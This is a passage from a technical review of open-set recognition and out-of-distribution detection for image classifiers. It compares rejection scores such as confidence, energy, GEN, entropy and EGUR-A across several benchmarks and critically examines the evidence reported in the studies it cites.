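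Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran a much broader comparison of 22 scores, including confidence, the largest logit, energy, GEN, and the Shannon, Rényi, collision and guessing entropies. Guessing entropy is the expected number of guesses needed to name the class, starting with the most probable one. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is $0.7\times1 + 0.2\times2 + 0.1\times3 = 1.4$.

The experiments used a convolutional network, VGG-13, trained in three ways, and a fine-tuned pretrained vision transformer, with five seeds per combination. The known classes came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100's 20 broader categories and TinyImageNet. The unknown datasets were grouped into near, mid and far by their distance from the known images in CLIP's feature space. Statistical tests were used to find groups of scores that could not be distinguished from the best. The main measure, AUGRC, is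 the share of inputs accepted in error, averaged over all acceptance rates.

| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the classifier's own mistakes | GEN, confidence, learned confidence | GEN, confidence |
| Near unknowns | Energy, largest logit | No single family |
| Mid unknowns | Energy and two scores based on feature geometry | Mostly reconstruction error of the features |
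| Far unknowns | Scores based on feature geometry | Mostly scores based on what a model of the known features fails to explain |

Shannon, Rényi and collision entropy are not among the scores that repeatedly perform best on unknown inputs. Guessing entropy is among the best once, for far unknowns with a transformer fine-tuned on TinyImageNet. GEN does well at finding mistakes, which fits the earlier distinction between doubt about the label and unfamiliarity. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that energy and the largest logit lose their lead on far unknowns because some of those images produce unusually large feature vectors, which raise both scores regardless of their direction.

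Two details limit how far this comparison applies to open-set recognition. The unknown datasets it lists are scenes, textures and house numbers, so "near" means the nearest of these, which may be much easier to reject than a held-out bird species. The researchers also tuned the temperature of the logit-based scores on known validation data, so a developer who computes entropy from the raw softmax may get a different ranking. The choice of evaluation metric mattered less, since the scoring method that did best on AUGRC was also among the best on FPR95 in 83% of 48 combinations of network, known data and distance.

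They then tried to predict which scores would work on a new network from the geometry of its features alone, such as how tightly each class clusters. They trained the predictor on VGG-13 and used it to list about eight scores for each ResNet-18 network. Compared with always using the best fixed score, the lists reduced the shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80%. However, this figure assumes that a developer uses the best score on each list, which they can't identify without unknown examples. Compared with random lists of the same length, which is a fairer test, the reduction is 36% for near and mid unknowns and 65% for far ones. On fine-tuned transformers and on 47 ImageNet networks, the predictor did about as well as a random list.

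Recent OpenOOD comparisons include the same scores. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a signal based on the network's features to each of 18 scores on the three standard OpenOOD networks. The scores include confidence, the largest logit, energy, GEN and KL matching. The combination did slightly worse than the original score on only a few measures. This suggests that much of the remaining improvement on near unknowns comes from information outside the logits, which none of these formulas can recover.

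Combining OpenOOD figures from several sources can be misleading, because figures from different papers can reflect different trained networks. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), for example, collects near-OOD and far-OOD results for over twenty methods, some from the OpenOOD leaderboard and some from the methods' own papers. A one-point difference between two rows may have nothing to do with the scores being compared.

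### Whether a better classifier is enough

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argued that much of the apparent progress in rejection came from better classification. They found that a classifier's ability to reject unknown classes correlated strongly with its accuracy on the known ones, across losses, architectures and datasets up to the size of ImageNet. Once they improved its accuracy, a plain classifier with a threshold on its largest logit matched or beat specialised methods on several benchmarks. Improving the accuracy of the best existing method helped it too, but it then differed only marginally in performance from the plain classifier.

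This is a strong reason to compare a new method with an equally accurate baseline. If the new method uses better data augmentation, the baseline should too. But the correlation doesn't show that every change that raises accuracy also improves rejection, because training changes the size and arrangement of the features as well as the predicted labels.

Later work only partly supports the claim. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a 2026 study by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The average AUROC of 21 scores rose with accuracy from the adversarially trained networks to the one trained with the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that raise accuracy through strong regularisation, such as mixing training images. None of the scores was best for every recipe.

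The advantage of specialised training also seems to depend on scale. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* cites a finding by Wang and colleagues (2025, separate from Lin Wang's review) that the benefit of Outlier Exposure fades as the benchmark grows. This fits the view of Vaze and colleagues that the underlying classifier deserves more attention, but it doesn't show that accuracy is the cause.

Better networks still miss many near unknowns. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a test from 655 images in ImageNet's validation set that had an ImageNet label but showed something else, such as a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray. They tried 21 scores on each of eight networks. The best FPR95 was 80.2% for a ResNet-50 and 64.4% for DINOv3-7B, a far larger pretrained network. Even DINOv3-7B therefore accepted nearly two thirds of the unknown images.

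A variant of the Mahalanobis score was best on six of the eight networks, but its lead was small (2.8 points on DINOv3-7B). With 655 images, an error rate of 64.4% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the results are stronger evidence that the task is hard than that one leading score is better than another.

### Unknowns that closely resemble a known class

Chen and colleagues measure how many unknown images the system accepts among those to which the classifier gives a confidence of at least 0.9. An unknown bird may look so much like a nighthawk that the classifier gives that label a confidence close to 1. Such mistakes are especially harmful in a system that sends only low-confidence cases to a person.

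On Aircraft, with a confidence threshold, replacing a ResNet-50 with DINOv2, a better network, raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly from 10.1% to 49.5%, but also raised false acceptances among high-confidence unknowns from 48.4% to 86.9%. This doesn't contradict Vaze and colleagues, whose claim concerns unknown inputs in general. The comparison uses each system's default threshold, and the two networks give high confidence to different sets of unknown images, so DINOv2 could still produce a better overall ranking.

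Shannon entropy can't solve this problem, because it is always low when confidence is very high. With 100 known classes, the maximum entropy is 4.605 nats, but a prediction with 99% confidence has an entropy between 0.056 nats, if one other class has all the remaining probability, and 0.102 nats, if the other 99 classes share it equally. A known bird and an unknown one that both get 99% confidence therefore fall in the same narrow range. Entropy could still separate them by how the last 1% is distributed, but nothing in ordinary training makes that distribution differ between known and unknown birds.

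Chen and colleagues did not test Shannon entropy, but they tested GEN, which gives more weight to small probabilities. They set every score's threshold to reject the same share of known images on each dataset. Each cell shows the share of all unknown images accepted, followed by the share of high-confidence unknown images accepted. Their proposed remedy is EGUR-A.

| Score | CUB, 41.1% of known rejected | Aircraft, 69.8% of known rejected | ImageNet-hard, 23.8% of known rejected |
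|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 9.7%, 26.1% | 11.6%, 32.6% | 24.1%, 84.7% |
| Energy | 14.7%, 33.3% | 18.5%, 46.6% | 13.9%, 44.1% |
| GEN | 13.9%, 33.1% | 16.0%, 42.1% | 14.6%, 46.8% |
| ViM | 12.9%, 24.6% | 7.8%, 9.7% | 11.6%, 36.0% |
| EGUR-A | 11.6%, 19.8% | 8.8%, 7.1% | 12.7%, 33.6% |

EGUR-A keeps the classifier's label as a candidate and makes four checks on whether the image's features fit that class:

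- they lie close to training examples of the class;
- they lie closer to those examples than to the examples of any other class;
- most of their nearest neighbours belong to the class;
- they lie clearly closer to the centre of the class than to any other centre.

Each check gives a strength between 0 and 1, and the local risk is one minus the lowest strength. For example, strengths of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 give a local risk of 0.9. Using the average strength instead would give a risk of only 0.375, because the three high strengths would offset the low one. EGUR-A then takes a weighted average of the local risk and a residual risk, which measures how far the features lie from the subspace that known training images mostly occupy. In this example, if the local risk has a weight of 0.8 and the residual risk is 0.2, the combined risk is 0.76. The system accepts the image if the combined risk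 is below a threshold set on known data.

EGUR-A still ends by thresholding a single score, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a change from thresholding a score to checking whether a class has enough evidence to accept an image. Unlike entropy and energy, this score uses the training examples of the predicted class, which the logits don't fully represent.

The table supports EGUR-A for high-confidence unknowns, where it has the lowest false acceptance rate on all three datasets, but not for unknowns in general, where it never has the lowest rate. The paper states that EGUR-A has a lower overall rate than confidence on CUB, but it compares EGUR-A's 11.6% with confidence's 16.3%, which was measured at a threshold that rejected only 23.8% of known birds. When both methods reject 41.1% of known birds, confidence has the lower rate, at 9.7%.

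The measure also disadvantages confidence, because it selects the unknown images that a confidence threshold is most likely to accept. Chen and colleagues report that with a cutoff of 0.99 instead of 0.9, confidence accepts 100% of the selected images on Aircraft and ImageNet-hard. This happens because the confidence thresholds are below 0.99, and any other score could look better on these images without being better overall. The measure is still worth reporting when confident mistakes do the most harm, as long as the overall rate appears beside it.

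Much of the benefit comes from the residual alone. Without the four checks, it accepted 33.8% of high-confidence unknowns on CUB, 7.0% on Aircraft and 32.3% on ImageNet-hard. The full method was much better only on CUB and slightly worse on the other two. Rejection rates for known classes are also very high, and a system that rejects 69.8% of known aircraft would be useful only where people can inspect most of the images.

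EGUR-A chooses the weight between the two risks using only known images, but its rule includes a fixed correction of 0.2 towards the residual. Chen and colleagues justify the correction with results on unknown images, where it lowered the high-confidence false acceptance rate on Aircraft from 11.0% to 7.1%. The design of the rule may therefore have benefited from the test data. They also checked the rule on a fourth dataset, Stanford Cars, where it chose the best available weight. The method can't help when an unknown class overlaps completely with a known class in the feature space, because it leaves the network unchanged.

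### Pretrained image-text models

Models such as CLIP learn from images paired with captions and can classify an image by comparing it with written class names. The model turns the image and each name into vectors, then computes the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and each name's vector. Rozumnyi and colleagues divide each cosine by a temperature of 0.01 and treat the results as logits, so confidence, entropy, energy and GEN all apply without further training.

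This low temperature turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability. Suppose an image's cosines with three class names are 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22. The logits are then 28, 25 and 22, which give a confidence of 0.95. Lowering all three cosines by 0.10 would leave the confidence the same and change only scores that depend on the overall level of the logits, such as energy, as with images A and B earlier.

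Rozumnyi and colleagues tried seven scores of this kind with eight image-text models on the 655 mislabelled ImageNet images. For at least one model, even the best of the seven had an FPR95 of 87.0%.

Some methods add names for things outside the known classes. NegLabel scores an image by the share of its total similarity that falls on known names. If $E_K$ is minus the free energy over the known names and $E_N$ is the same quantity over the negative names, the score is

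$$\frac{1}{1+e^{E_N-E_K}},$$

so the method thresholds the difference between two energies. If the image above also has a cosine of 0.30 with the name "Denison barb", then $E_N$ is 30 and its score is 0.12. The system can now reject a fish that it would otherwise have called an electric ray with 95% confidence.

The result depends on having the right negative names. NegLabel takes them from WordNet, a large database of English words, and keeps those least similar to the known names. That could leave out close relatives of the known classes, which are the names needed to reject near unknowns. A later method, EOE, uses a language model to generate names of plausible outliers instead. No combination of network and method that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had an FPR95 below 51%.

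With these models, "unknown" can only mean that a class is missing from the label list. The model may have been trained on thousands of captioned photographs of it. The same is true of many image classifiers. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested several networks that were first trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, a larger collection. Two common sets of unknown images, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD, also come from that collection, so those networks may have learned the labels of the "unknown" classes before fine-tuning removed them from the list.

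Earlier exposure to an unknown class can help or hurt a model's ability to reject it. If the developer supplies "Denison barb" as a negative name, a model that has already learned the phrase can use it. Without negative names, fine-tuning may make rejection harder. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that a network pretrained on dogs, foxes and wolves, then fine-tuned on a list that includes only dogs, may extend its region for dogs to cover foxes and wolves. They offer this to explain why fine-tuned transformers behave differently, but they did not test it directly.

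Exposure in pretraining doesn't invalidate a test if the deployed system will use the same pretrained model and meet similar classes. But the result may not hold for things the model has never seen, such as a new product or a part made by one company. The images selected by Rozumnyi and colleagues can't test this case, because annotators kept an image only if they could name its class, with help from image search and a language model's description. A developer who expects such objects should photograph some that appeared after the pretraining data was collected and report the false acceptance rate on them separately.
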